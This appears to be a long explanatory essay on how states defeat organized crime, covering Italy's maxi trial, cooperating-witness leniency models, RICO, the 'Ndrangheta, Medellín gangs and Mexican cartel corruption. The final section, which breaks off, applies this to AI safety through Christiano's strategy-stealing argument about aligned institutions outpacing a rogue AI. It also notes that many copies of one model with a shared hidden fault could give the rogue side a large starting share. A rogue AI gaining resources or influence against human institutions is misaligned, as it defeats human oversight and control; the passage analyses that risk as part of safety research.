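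Riina, whom the court had sentenced in his absence, expected the appeals to undo the verdict, as appeals often had. The appeal court softened it in December 1990. In August 1991 the mafia arranged the murder of Antonino Scopelliti, the prosecutor preparing the state's case for the final hearing. But on 30 January 1992 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, cancelled most of the concessions and upheld the Buscetta theorem. From then on prosecutors no longer had to prove Cosa Nostra's existence and structure again for every defendant.

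### The murders of 1992 and Cosa Nostra's decline

Less than four months after the ruling, Riina's men blew up Falcone's car on the motorway outside Palermo with about half a ton of explosives, killing him, his wife and three police guards. In July a car bomb killed Paolo Borsellino, who had led the investigation with Falcone, and five of his guards.

The government responded with measures it had previously lacked the political support to take. From July 1992 until 1998, thousands of soldiers guarded courts and magistrates' homes in Sicily and ran checkpoints, which freed police officers for investigation. The government also extended a strict prison regime, known by its article number, 41-bis, to mafia prisoners and moved hundreds of them to island prisons. A prisoner under 41-bis spends most of the day alone, and staff read his letters. He usually gets one visit a month, through glass,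 and officers record it. These restrictions are meant to stop him giving orders, since Sicilian bosses had previously run their businesses from ordinary cells with little trouble.

The mafia fought the new rules with violence aimed at changing policy, as Lessing's theory predicts. Bombs in Florence and Milan killed ten people in 1993. Police had arrested Riina that January, after he had spent 23 years on the run. The bombings stopped within a year and had not led to the repeal of 41-bis. In 1997 a Sicilian court gave life sentences to 24 people, nearly the whole ruling council of Cosa Nostra, for Falcone's murder (Los Angeles Times, *31 Italian Mafiosi Convicted*, 1997).

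Cosa Nostra still exists, but it has not rebuilt the organization that Riina led. In February 2025 police raided it to prevent it from forming a new governing body. Investigators had recorded one member, Giancarlo Romano, complaining that the mafia no longer produced mobsters of the old quality, according to a press account republished by the security company Red Sky Alliance. Rivals had shot Romano dead before the raid.

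### Why a mafioso talks

Cooperation like Buscetta's was exceptional until 1991, when parliament adopted a policy of encouraging it. One decree raised the penalties for mafia crimes but cut them sharply for members who supplied useful evidence. Another created a protection programme for these witnesses. By the early 2010s more than a thousand mafiosi had cooperated.

Acconcia and colleagues modelled the choice facing a member under investigation. In simplified form, he should talk if

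(1 − r)S + L < pS + θ

Here S is the sentence he faces, r is the share of it that the state forgives, L is the harm he expects from the mafia's revenge, p is the chance that a court convicts him if he stays silent, and θ is the personal strain of standing trial. The table leaves out θ and uses invented numbers, with a 20-year sentence and L also measured in years.

| Situation | Chance of conviction if silent | Cost of silence | Cost of talking | Result |
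|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency or protection, weak courts | 20% | 4 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Silence |
| Sentence cut by 60% | 20% | 4 | 8 + 15 = 23 | Silence |
| Cut, and protection that lowers the cost of revenge to 4 | 20% | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Silence |
| Cut, protection and effective courts | 70% | 14 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Talks |
| The same, but he must also testify against his brothers (a further cost of 10) | 70% | 14 | 8 + 4 + 10 = 22 | Silence |

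None of the three changes is enough alone. Wiretaps, a well-organized prosecution and the law on membership all matter here because they raise the chance of conviction, which makes a reduced sentence worth having. In the last row, even a complete amnesty would only lower the penalty for talking to 14, the same as for silence, so the member would also need a reward. The model also implies that rewards should be offered to members of organizations with strong internal loyalty.

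Leniency also has a drawback in the model. A recruit who knows he can trade information for freedom expects a shorter sentence, so he will join for lower pay. An overly generous programme could therefore make crime cheaper to organize.

Protecting cooperators and witnesses is a large undertaking for the state and hard on the people protected. Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025) reports that Italy was protecting 3,090 people at the end of 2024, made up of 707 former criminals who had cooperated, 54 innocent witnesses, and their relatives, including 922 children. Some of the children arrive speaking only dialect and struggle to settle in a new region, and adults commonly suffer from anxiety and depression. Only 14 cooperators found work that year. The programme is also shrinking. In 2024 it provisionally admitted 71 cooperators, while 207 left, 48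 of them for breaking its rules.

Innocent witnesses have fewer votes than most groups and cannot trade testimony for a lighter sentence. *Abbandonati dallo Stato dopo aver denunciato la mafia* (Baudino, 2026) collects complaints from people who said the state had abandoned them after they reported the mafia. One thought politicians saw such witnesses as a terrible investment.

### RICO and the Commission trial

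The main law against organized crime in the United States, which has no general crime of belonging to the Mafia, is the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970. It makes it a crime to run an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering. The enterprise can be a company, a union or an informal group. A pattern requires at least two connected crimes from a long list that includes murder, extortion, bribery and drug dealing, normally committed within ten years of each other. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if one of the underlying crimes does, and the defendant forfeits what they gained.

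Before RICO, a prosecutor might convict a gunman of murder and a bookmaker of illegal gambling, in separate trials, without convicting the man who took a share from both. Under RICO, he can show a jury the whole business in one trial, including crimes that different people committed over many years, as long as each defendant took part in the enterprise through crimes of his own or agreed to its criminal conduct. The act was part of a larger law that also created the federal witness protection programme, which later gave Buscetta a new identity.

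Prosecutors made little use of RICO against the Mafia's leaders in the 1970s. In February 1985 Rudolph Giuliani, then the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, charged the heads of New York's five Mafia families with running the Commission as a criminal enterprise. The charges covered a concrete cartel, which decided who won large building contracts and took 2 per cent, and the 1979 murder of a boss, Carmine Galante. Much of the evidence came from hidden microphones, including one in the Jaguar in which an associate drove Anthony Corallo, head of the Lucchese family, around the city.

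Eight men stood trial in New York in the autumn of 1986, while the maxi trial was under way in Palermo. Defence lawyers admitted to the jury that the Mafia and its Commission existed, but argued that membership was no crime. This would have amounted to a confession in Palermo, where membership was itself a crime. It was a reasonable defence in New York, but it failed because the jury accepted that the defendants had committed the listed crimes. In January 1987 the judge sentenced seven of them to 100 years each and the eighth to 40.

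The families replaced their leaders, as criminal groups usually do, but the replacements knew the penalty a RICO conviction now carried. Salvatore Gravano, second in command of the Gambino family, admitted to taking part in 19 murders and testified in 1992 against his boss, John Gotti, who died in prison. Gravano served about five years. The government also used RICO's civil provisions, which require less proof than a criminal trial, to put the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, under court supervision in 1989. This took away a source of income that had survived the jailing of individual mobsters.

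### Measuring what leniency achieved

The most careful statistical study is of the Italian programme. Acconcia and colleagues started with murders because the police discover nearly all of them, whereas extra effort by investigators raises the recorded number of most other crimes. Mafia murders in Italy rose to 719 in 1991, about half the number of all other intentional murders. They then fell to 119 in 2007, about a fifth of the others. They peaked at about the same time in Naples, Caserta, Catania and Reggio Calabria, whose mafias were not fighting a single war whose end could explain the shared timing. Robberies and kidnappings not linked to extortion kept rising in the 1990s.

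The fall was 83 per cent, but it is hard to say how much of it leniency caused, because the maxi trial verdicts became final, the army arrived and the isolation regime began within a year or so of the programme. Murders are also an imperfect measure of a mafia's business, because groups that agree to share a market have less reason to kill each other. The Jerusalem Post reports that Italy's antimafia investigators have described the mafias as moving from turf wars to structured cooperation.

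A comparison of two similar offences does more to isolate the programme's effect. The 1991 decree let members of mafia-type associations earn leniency, but not members of ordinary criminal associations. The comparison uses the ratio of prosecutions to police-reported cases for each offence, which can exceed one because a defector may reveal crimes the police never knew about. The ratio for mafia cases had been lower than the ratio for ordinary ones, but it jumped in 1992 and later reached about two, while the ordinary ratio stayed around one. In the provinces of the four main mafia regions, the ratio rose by 0.116 a year for mafia cases and by 0.029 for ordinary ones between 1993 and 2005.

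Provincial data began only after the reform, so the researchers could not check whether the two trends differed before it. They also conceded that the government may have moved resources towards fighting the mafia at the same time, or introduced leniency because prosecutors had noticed that many mafiosi were ready to defect.

Their last test was whether fewer members cooperate where courts acquit defendants more often, as the model predicts. They found this pattern in data for 2000 to 2007 from the ten judicial districts with the strongest mafias, after allowing for lasting differences between districts and for changes common to the whole country. Their largest estimate implies that a rise of ten percentage points in a district's acquittal rate goes with about two or three fewer new cooperators a year. That estimate uses past corruption convictions to predict acquittals, which is sound only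 if those convictions don't affect cooperation in any other way. The simpler estimates were considerably smaller but in the same direction.

### False witnesses, long trials and guilt by association

Someone who can shorten their sentence by accusing others has a motive to invent accusations. In 1983 members of the Camorra, the mafia of Naples, falsely named the television presenter Enzo Tortora as a drug dealer. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, but an appeal court cleared him in 1986.

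A worse case followed Borsellino's murder. Vincenzo Scarantino, a small-time criminal, falsely confessed to a role in the bombing and accused others, and courts gave seven men life sentences for the attack. In 2008 Gaspare Spatuzza, a mafioso already in prison, told investigators that he had stolen the car that held the bomb. The courts suspended the seven sentences in 2011 and cleared the men in 2017. A second cooperating witness exposed the first, which partly supports using such witnesses, but he spoke 16 years after the bombing. Judges now look for independent evidence before they rely on a defector's word, and wiretaps and bank records are valuable partly because they provide it.

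The bargains can be hard to accept even when the testimony is true. *Four sentenced for killing anti-mafia judge* (The Local, 2014) reports that Spatuzza, who also helped the police convict others for Falcone's murder, received 12 years, while two co-defendants got life and a third got 30 years. Giovanni Brusca, who set off the bomb that killed Falcone, left prison in 2021 after 25 years. Prosecutors can answer that neither man's accomplices would have gone to prison without such deals. That argument does not justify punishing prisoners for silence. Italian law long denied parole to mafiosi serving life unless they cooperated. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that refusing to cooperate does not prove a prisoner is still dangerous, since he may fear for his family.

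Trying an organization as a whole also makes it easier to convict people on the margins. The Buscetta theorem went furthest, treating membership of the Commission as evidence of responsibility for murders. The criminologist Letizia Paoli sees the Commission as a place where independent families consulted each other, with deliberately limited power, rather than as a board of directors. If so, a member might have had no say in a particular killing. The rules of evidence are the main safeguard. In Italian parliamentary minutes published by GI-TOC (2022), a speaker insisted that political convictions are very different from judicial evidence, which only an independent judge may weigh. The 114 acquittals in Palermo, more than twice the 45 that prosecutors had requested, suggest that the judges there took the distinction seriously. El Salvador's mass trials give defendants far less protection.

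This care takes time. The trial of the Camorra's Casalesi clan began in 1998 and ended ten years later with 16 life sentences, after more than 500 witnesses had testified. During such a long trial, a clan can find new leaders and threaten witnesses. Delay also gives a mafioso more reason to stay silent, since he may reasonably hope that the case will collapse before it reaches him.

### Why the 'Ndrangheta fared better

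The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, faced the same laws as Cosa Nostra, but at the end of 2008 only 95 of the 833 former mafiosi in the protection programme had come from it or testified about it. The Sicilian mafia and the Camorra accounted for about a third each. International Viewpoint's *Hundreds sentenced in the maxi-trial of the 'Ndrangheta* gives a similar count of 100 cooperators out of 794 for 1994 to 2007.

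The most common explanation is that the 'Ndrangheta recruits through blood and marriage (ISDP, a Swedish research institute, 2023), so a defector often has to send his own father or brothers to prison. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the usual sentence reduction isn't enough. Prosecutors and politicians have argued for more generous terms in Calabria for this reason and because corruption there is widespread. In Sicily, Riina's war made defection easier because he killed many of the relatives whom rival mafiosi would have protected by keeping silent.

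Members of the 'Ndrangheta also know less about their organization. *Mafia Excellence* (2023), a post on the blog Cosa Nostra News, describes a system in which rank determines how much a member may learn. One senior rank is called *trequartino* because it symbolically gives access to three-quarters of the organization's secrets. A defector from the lower ranks can therefore help convict the people he worked with but not those above them.

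The 'Ndrangheta's structure also made it harder to repeat Falcone's argument. Its local clans, called *'ndrine*, run their own affairs. A council that ISDP calls the Crimine sits above them, but Italian courts did not finally accept that the 'Ndrangheta was a single organization until 2016, 24 years after the ruling on Cosa Nostra. Until then, prosecutors had to build much of each case against a clan from the beginning.

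The Calabrian 'Ndrangheta also gained from the mistakes of Sicily's Cosa Nostra. *What is the 'Ndrangheta*, by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), reports that the 'Ndrangheta built up its cocaine trade with Latin American suppliers while Cosa Nostra was fighting the state. The murders of Falcone and Borsellino had turned the public and the police mainly against Palermo's bosses. The 'Ndrangheta did not kill famous judges in its own name, so it attracted fewer soldiers and investigators, much as a quiet cartel would under conditional repression. The Jordan Times' *Five things to know about Italy's 'Ndrangheta mafia* reports that it now operates in more than 40 countries. How much it earns is less certain. ISDP cites yearly revenue of nearly $72 billion, several times what Calderoni estimated for all the Italian mafias together.

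Family loyalty has proved weaker in recent years than its reputation suggested. In January 2021 more than 300 people went on trial, accused of belonging to the clans around Vibo Valentia, in Calabria, or of helping them. One of the prosecution's most important witnesses was Emanuele Mancuso, a relative of the area's leading boss. In November 2023 the court convicted 207 defendants and acquitted 131.

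## Taxes, public cooperation and corruption

Wiretaps, soldiers and witness protection cost money every year, and they achieve little if neighbours refuse to talk or the officer in charge works for the mafia. A state therefore has to keep renewing its advantage over criminal groups through taxes and help from the public, and corruption weakens that advantage.

### What states and gangs can tax

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why a thief who stays in one place may start to behave like a government. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit who controls a territory can collect every year, so he gains by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile and by keeping other thieves out.

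Suppose a village produces 100 a year untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A bandit who takes everything gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. A ruler who takes half gets 25 a year, the most any tax rate can raise, and by the fifth year he has collected more than the bandit. He also has a reason to build roads, because he collects half of any extra output. He profits from a road that costs 10 if it raises output by more than 20. Olson called a stake this large an encompassing interest. A modern government that collects 40 or 50 per cent of national income has such an interest, but most gangs don't.

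Gangs in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, have only a small stake in the businesses they charge. The city has about 350 small gangs, called *combos*, spread across nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses and interviewed 140 gang members. Many combos charge a weekly security fee, known locally as a *vacuna* (vaccine), and the median business that paid it gave up about 3 per cent of its profits. A gang with a 3 per cent share would gain from a road only if the road raised profits by more than 33 times its cost, and Medellín's gangs almost never provide infrastructure.

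A larger stake can make an armed group govern more. Blattman and colleagues cite research from eastern Congo, where roving warlords settled down and provided security and justice in places with large mining revenues that were easy to tax. But Olson's argument also depends on how long the bandit expects to stay, and a gang leader who thinks he will be in prison next year has little reason to limit what he takes now.

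Most criminal income comes from a few markets that the law keeps profitable. Thomas Schelling, another American economist, argued in essays of 1967 and 1971 that the main business of organized crime was extorting people who sold illegal goods and services, not selling them. An illegal bookmaker is an ideal victim because he has a steady cash income, the gang can find him as easily as his customers can, and he can't go to the police. Banning these goods and services also keeps out honest competitors, which protects lawbreakers much as a tariff protects a domestic industry. Schelling concluded that legal competition could destroy some criminal monopolies.

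The decline of the American Mafia partly fits this argument. According to Blattman and colleagues, prosecutors attributed its defeat partly to the slow loss of its income from loan-sharking, illegal lotteries and labour racketeering, and partly to tougher investigation and sentencing.

A state has a much broader tax base than a gang, and it can tax openly. Medellín spent $2.23 per resident on its civilian security department in 1985, $39.50 in 2007 and more than $50 ten years later, all in 2019 dollars. It had 1.4 police officers per thousand people in 1983 and 3.6 in 2017. In neighbourhoods where gangs charge a *vacuna*, or protection fee, about a tenth of residents said they paid it, typically $1 a week. Averaged across all households there, that is roughly $5 a year each. The gangs earn far more from drug sales, but those sales depend on a handful of corners and on customers who could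 buy elsewhere.

Greater revenue doesn't necessarily make the state more popular. In Medellín, municipal taxes took about 6 per cent of business profits, and 54 per cent of businesses thought they were too high. Only 27 per cent thought the gang's fees were too high, although 89 per cent disapproved of them.

### Reporting, testifying and refusing to pay

The police rely on residents for information that would be very expensive to gather in any other way, and gangs know this. "The community shields you according to your behavior," one leader told Blattman and colleagues. Others described neighbours who hid them or warned them when the police were coming, and a prosecutor said that the gangs' efforts to win people over made it hard to find witnesses. Only 46 per cent of the residents surveyed agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its local gang. Some feared what would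 replace it, and others were satisfied with its work.

People who seem likely to report extortion can avoid it even if they never call the police. One gang member said his group did not charge certain grocers because they were more likely to report it. Elsewhere people have less choice. About half of respondents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay, while the other half thought the gang would only stop protecting them.

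Where the mafia is strong, a business owner who is alone in refusing to pay protection money can be killed. In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published an open letter saying that he would not pay. Other business owners gave him little support, and the mafia murdered him that August. In 2004 young people in the city founded Addiopizzo ("goodbye, protection money"), which publishes a list of businesses that refuse to pay and asks customers to shop at them. Hundreds of businesses have joined.

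The list works because a mafia, like the police, can be overloaded when too many people defy it. Suppose the fee is 1,000 a year, an attack costs a shop 50,000, and the mafia can attack ten shops a year before the police response does it too much damage. If 50 shops refuse to pay, each has a one-in-five chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 10,000, so paying is much cheaper. If 500 refuse, the expected loss is 1,000, the same as the fee, and if more than 500 refuse, refusing is cheaper. The mafia's best response is the one Kleiman recommended to the police, which is to announce an order of priority and attack the organizers first. Grassi's murder had much the same effect, so the first few people to refuse need the most protection.

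### What Medellín's gangs did when the city governed more

If residents turn to gangs because the state is absent, gangs should retreat when the state does more. Blattman and colleagues tested this in Medellín, where the city council divided six districts into 16 in 1987, creating 13 new borders. The police and the city's dispute-resolution offices worked within these districts, so two neighbouring blocks that had shared a police station might now have different ones, one much farther away than the other. Schools and clinics stayed open to everyone. As security spending grew over the next three decades, blocks closer to their district's headquarters stood to benefit more.

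The researchers matched some 570 pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of the new borders. In the median pair, the change left one block about 400 metres closer to its headquarters than the other. In 2019 they asked people how often the state and the gang responded to 17 common problems, such as thefts, unpaid debts and street fights. On the closer blocks, people reported about 11 per cent more activity by the state and 24 per cent more by the gang. The difference in gang activity probably isn't due to chance, but the difference in state activity easily could be. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that being closer raised gang activity more than state activity.

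Gang leaders gave a reason for governing that had little to do with fees. Fights and robberies bring in the police, who scare off drug buyers, demand bribes or seize drugs. A gang that keeps its streets quiet protects its drug income. The researchers put this into a model in which a gang chooses how much protection to provide, given what the state provides. The gang's response to one more unit of state protection is

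(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Here π is what the gang would earn from drugs and other illegal business if it fully controlled the block. γ measures how readily residents accept state protection in place of the gang's, and β measures how fast the gang's fee falls as it offers more protection. λ is the amount by which extra state protection raises the return to the gang's own governing, in terms of the share of π it keeps. δ measures how that return changes as the gang governs more, and is normally negative.

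With no drug income, π is zero and the gang's response to each unit of governance the state adds is −γ/2β, so the gang retreats. If γ is 0.5, β is 1 and δ is zero, it withdraws a quarter of a unit. With the same values but λπ equal to 1, the response becomes +0.25 and the gang governs more. If the share of π that the gang keeps follows the contest success function with m = 1, λ is positive only where the gang already governs more than the state. Where the state governs more, λ is negative, so the gang retreats even if the neighbourhood's drug income is high.

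The survey results partly support the model. Gangs responded to a closer police station mainly on blocks near likely sites for a profitable drug market, and hardly at all on blocks far from such sites. But governing did not win gangs the loyalty their leaders expected. Near the likely drug markets, a closer police station lowered trust in both the state and the gang. Residents seemed to dislike the drug trade itself, whoever kept order around it.

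No block-level data on gangs exist from before 1987, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether gangs had been equally strong on both sides of each border. But 15 of 17 other characteristics, including education, population and age, showed no clear relationship with the change in distance.

The second study, *State-Building in the City* by Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2026), tested a deliberate increase in city services. The researchers worked with the mayor's office to choose 80 small areas of up to ten blocks each, and randomly assigned half to a programme called Operación Convivencia. It ran for 20 months from April 2018, cost about $27,500 per area and involved no extra police. Each area in the programme got its own full-time liaison officer, who helped residents take complaints to the city. Normally one liaison covered about 540 blocks. The city also held community meetings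 and weekend festivals, where its agencies explained their services.

Residents hardly noticed the programme. On average it changed neither their opinion of the state nor their opinion of the gang, and it may have slightly worsened their view of how well the state handled disorder. The researchers had expected the largest gains where the gang was strongest and the state weakest, but areas where the state was weaker saw no improvement. Where the state had been relatively strong, its legitimacy rose by about 10 per cent, an index of reported crime fell by 40 per cent, and emergency calls fell by 45 per cent.

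The city had kept fewer of its promises in the weaker areas, where liaisons reported such failures about twice as often. One liaison gathered more than 60 people for a meeting that no city official attended. The researchers suggest that politicians may put money where it brings quick results, leaving the worst-governed areas in what they call a "neglect trap". They treat this as a hypothesis because it rests on splitting 80 areas into two groups, and the pattern did not appear in one of the three other splits they tried.

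The gangs did not react to the programme. Two-thirds of liaisons reported no interference, and most of the others said that the gang only watched. Gang members worried about the police and saw civilian staff as harmless. Neither study therefore shows a gang retreating because the city governed more. But both studies took place in one city, and the border comparison measured the effect of a difference of a few hundred metres. In the model, a very large increase in state protection could still push gangs out.

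Blattman and colleagues think the most likely way to weaken gang rule is to cut drug income, for example by treating addiction or legalizing marijuana. But a gang with no drug trade to protect has less reason to treat residents well. El Salvador's gangs, which had hardly any retail drug trade, extorted people heavily and kept little order in return.

### How a weak state let the Sicilian mafia spread

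Sicily was closer to the usual account, in which a criminal group does what a weak state fails to do. Soon after unification the island had about 5 metres of railway per thousand inhabitants, against 127 in Italy as a whole, and about a third as many primary school teachers. Troops were always present, but the distant government could seldom enforce the law. By 1885 the mafia was established in some sulphur-mining towns and around Palermo, where owners of lemon and orange groves needed protection for trees that took years to bear fruit. It was not yet widespread in the countryside.

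*Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) traces the Sicilian mafia's expansion to a drought that ruined harvests in 1893. Peasants joined a socialist movement called the Fasci, unrelated to the later fascists, and demanded better pay, longer contracts, land and lower taxes on staple foods. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians could not rely on the state to resist these demands, so they turned to the mafia.

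The researchers used the drought to estimate how the mafia affected the towns it entered. Comparing towns with and without the mafia would be misleading, because it may have chosen places that were already poor or badly governed. The drought helps avoid this problem because nobody could control the rainfall in 1893. Towns where the drought was worse were more likely to have a peasant movement, and the mafia was more likely to spread to them, even after accounting for mines, citrus groves and its earlier presence. Rainfall in other years had no such effect.

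The towns where the drought had brought in the mafia had lower literacy and poorer public services in the early twentieth century. They also had much less political competition, with votes in parliamentary elections concentrated on fewer candidates. The effects on literacy and services were weaker from the 1960s to the 1980s, but the effect on political competition persisted.

The method assumes that the drought influenced later conditions only through the mafia. Social and economic conditions before 1893 were unrelated to the drought, which makes it unlikely that permanent differences between towns explain the results. But a bad harvest might have had other lasting effects, for instance by driving families to emigrate. The defeat of the peasant movement might also have kept wages and schooling down, even without the mafia.

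Local officials helped the mafia long before the drought. In 1875 Diego Tajani, a former chief prosecutor in Palermo, told parliament that the mafia was "dangerous and invincible because it is an instrument of local government". Such ties persisted, and between 2001 and 2014 the national government put 43 Sicilian municipalities under outside administrators because of mafia involvement.

Organized crime also weakens the state's finances when it captures a town hall. Acemoglu and colleagues cite two studies of southern Italy that found infiltrated councils collected less local tax and spent money less well. They also cite a third study, which estimated that organized crime had lowered income per person in the region. A mafia can therefore reduce the tax revenue that pays for the police, while its own income may hardly fall.

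### Bribes backed by threats

Officials in such towns may cooperate out of fear as well as greed. *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, models the two together. In the model, an official accepts a bribe if it is worth more than the expected punishment minus the harm he would suffer by refusing. If the expected punishment is 12 and a gang can credibly threaten harm of 8, any bribe above 4 is enough.

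The table below extends this with invented numbers. The official's salary is 30, the expected cost of taking a bribe is 12, and the favour is worth 10 to the gang.

| Harm the gang can threaten | Bribe needed | Does the gang buy the favour? | Value of the job to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No | 30 |
| 5 | 7 | Yes | 25 |
| 8 | 4 | Yes | 22 |
| 12 | 0 | Yes | 18 |

Without threats, the bribe an official would accept costs the gang more than the favour is worth, so the official stays honest. A moderate threat lowers that bribe enough to make it worth paying. Because the official accepts, the gang rarely has to carry out the threat, and a corrupt town can look peaceful.

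The last column shows the paper's most original point, that threats change who is willing to hold public office by making it less attractive. Someone who could earn 27 elsewhere would take the job in the first row but in none of the others, so violence drives away the people with the best alternatives, even if the gang never threatens them personally.

Harsher penalties for corruption help only up to a point. If the expected penalty for taking a bribe rose to 20, a gang that could threaten harm worth 8 would have to pay 12, and would decide against it. A gang that could threaten harm worth 12 would have to pay only 8, and would still buy the favour. The state therefore has to protect officials from threats as well as punish them for corruption, especially where gangs can kill without much fear of arrest.

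Evidence from Italy is consistent with the model but does not test it directly. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a study by Alberto Alesina, Salvatore Piccolo and Paolo Pinotti found that regions with strong criminal organizations have more murders in the years before elections. In Sicily, killings of politicians reduced the vote for left-wing parties and made elected officials less active against the mafia.

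Criminal groups also offer politicians votes, which are more useful to them than money. Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca found that the mafia supported the Christian Democrats, Italy's dominant party, between 1946 and 1992, and gained advantages in the construction industry in return. A group that already controls a neighbourhood can deliver votes easily, and a politician who wins with its help may depend on it at the next election too.

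### Mexican officials accused of working for cartels

Genaro García Luna is the highest-ranking Mexican official convicted in a US court of working for a cartel. He was public security minister under President Calderón and oversaw the federal police during the crackdown on the cartels. In 2023 a New York jury found him guilty of taking bribes and of drug trafficking for the Sinaloa Cartel. In *The Mafia State*, Baeke (2025) cites the case as evidence of how far criminal influence reached. The case also affects how to interpret the federal police's budget in those years, since the man overseeing the force was taking bribes from one of the cartels it was fighting.

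Corruption in Mexico extends beyond ministers. In a 2017 survey by the anti-corruption organization Transparency International, which Baeke also cites, 51 per cent of Mexicans reported paying a bribe for basic public services, the highest share among the Latin American countries it covered. When a cartel offers a police officer a bribe, the practice is therefore already familiar, though the sum is larger.

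On 29 April 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Rubén Rocha Moya, the governor of Sinaloa, and nine other current or former officials, accusing them of helping the Chapitos, the Sinaloa Cartel faction led by El Chapo's sons, move drugs into the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. indicts Mexican governor on drug trafficking charges* (2026), the Justice Department alleges that the Chapitos helped Rocha Moya win the 2021 election by kidnapping and intimidating his rivals, and that he promised to protect them in return. Scannell and Rios (2026), in *US charges governor of Mexico’s Sinaloa state and 9 others*, also report an allegation that cartel members stole ballot boxes.

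None of this has been through a trial. Rocha Moya "categorically and absolutely" denied the charges and called them part of an attack on Mexico's sovereignty, as CBS News' *U.S. charges 10 Mexican officials, including Sinaloa governor, with drug trafficking* reports. Mexico's foreign ministry said the American extradition requests lacked sufficient evidence.

If the allegations are true, they show how cheaply a cartel can buy help from public officials. Prosecutors say that Juan Valenzuela Millán, a former commander in the Culiacán police, took about $41,000 a month and shared it with other officers, and that the Chapitos got to use patrol cars and radios. They also accuse him of helping to kidnap a US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) informant and another person, both of whom the cartel killed. A deputy state attorney general allegedly received about $11,000 a month for preventing arrests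 and warning the Chapitos of US-supported operations.

The two payments together come to about $620,000 a year, roughly one part in 20,000 of the UN's estimate of what Mexican groups earn from drugs. The Chapitos are only one faction, so the payments would be a larger share of their own earnings, but still a tiny one. For that money the cartel would have gained taxpayer-funded equipment and information that gunmen could not obtain.

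The charges also marked a change in American policy, from pursuing drug lords to pursuing the politicians who allegedly take their money (Sheridan, 2026, *For years, the US went after Mexico’s drug lords*). The Mexican government has been more hesitant. President Claudia Sheinbaum's campaign against the cartels has mostly targeted criminals rather than the elected officials they corrupt, according to the New York Times' *U.S. indicts Mexican governor and 9 others*. She says that her government is rooting out corruption and points to its discovery of large-scale fuel theft and tax fraud in the navy. That case involves both halves of the state's advantage, because the government lost tax revenue and found disloyal officers in a force it relies on against the cartels.

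Rocha Moya belongs to Sheinbaum's party and is an old friend of her predecessor, López Obrador. ProPublica's *Un punto muerto entre EE.UU. y México* (2026) reports that by July Sheinbaum had refused to arrest the accused officials. In August Rocha Moya announced that he was stepping down again, according to AFP's *Mexican governor facing US drug charges says leaving office again* (2026). In early December a former head of the DEA, Derek Maltz, was still asking Mexico to detain him and hand him over (Hernández, *Ex director de la DEA pide a México detener a Rocha Moya*, 2026). A government may have good reasons to reject weak evidence from abroad, but when a party is reluctant to investigate its own governors, it is harder for the public to tell whether the evidence is weak or the party is protecting the governor.

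### What disloyalty does to the state's advantage

A disloyal officer counts twice, because the state loses his strength and the gang gains it. At m = 1, ten units of state strength have a 71 per cent chance of beating a gang's four. If three of the ten work for the gang, each side has seven and the odds are even, though the state's national total has hardly changed.

Most corrupt officers pass information to the gang rather than fight for it, though, and a large force can be a disadvantage when it comes to leaks. If each person who knows about a planned raid has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, a leak becomes more likely as more people know.

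| People who know the plan | Chance of a leak at 1% each | Chance of a leak at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 350 | 97% | 30% |

Bringing in more people improves the state's odds if the raid stays secret, but makes secrecy less likely. Making each person ten times more trustworthy helps far more than hiring. The risk of leaks may be one reason governments plan important raids in small units and tell everyone else as late as possible. Where officials can be bribed, the ratio of a state's budget to a cartel's income therefore overstates the state's advantage, and a larger budget won't correct this unless some of the money is spent on vetting, protecting and supervising officials.

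A state can cope with a good deal of corruption if gangs can influence only one level of it. Medellín has about a dozen gang members for every police officer on duty, and gangs often pay patrol officers to leave them alone. But patrol officers have arrest quotas to meet, so the payments reduce arrests only somewhat. When a killing or a gang war breaks out, specialized officers arrive from outside the neighbourhood. A former prison gang leader told Blattman and colleagues that the deal does not include these officers. The police are a national force and regularly rotate their senior officers, so it is hard to buy influence above the local level. In Bello, just north of the city, criminal groups appear to have captured much of the local government.

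## The argument that the larger side stays ahead when both are equally intelligent

Police officers and traffickers are about equally intelligent, and most states have stayed far ahead of their criminals for generations. Some people who work on AI safety hope that aligned institutions could stay ahead of rogue AI in the same way.

1. A rogue AI starts with a small share of the world's resources, such as money, machines and compute, and aligned institutions hold nearly all the rest.
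2. Aligned institutions have AI that is about as able as the rogue AI.
3. Aligned institutions can use any plan for gaining influence that the rogue AI can use, and it works about as well for them per unit of resources.
4. Each side's share of influence therefore stays close to what it was at the start.

The conclusion follows fairly directly from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Even the premise that rogue AI starts with a small share is a large assumption, because it requires most of the world's AI systems to be aligned when a rogue one appears. Developers run many copies of a single model, and if every copy of a widely used model had the same hidden fault, the rogue side might start with 60 per cent of the world's AI. By the same reasoning, it would then keep that share.

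### Copying the other side's plan

Paul Christiano set out the argument in 2019 in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposed that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. If the AI buys chip factories, so do they. The 100 players are equal and follow the same plan, so each should expect to end up with about 1 per cent, which leaves humans with about 99 per cent.

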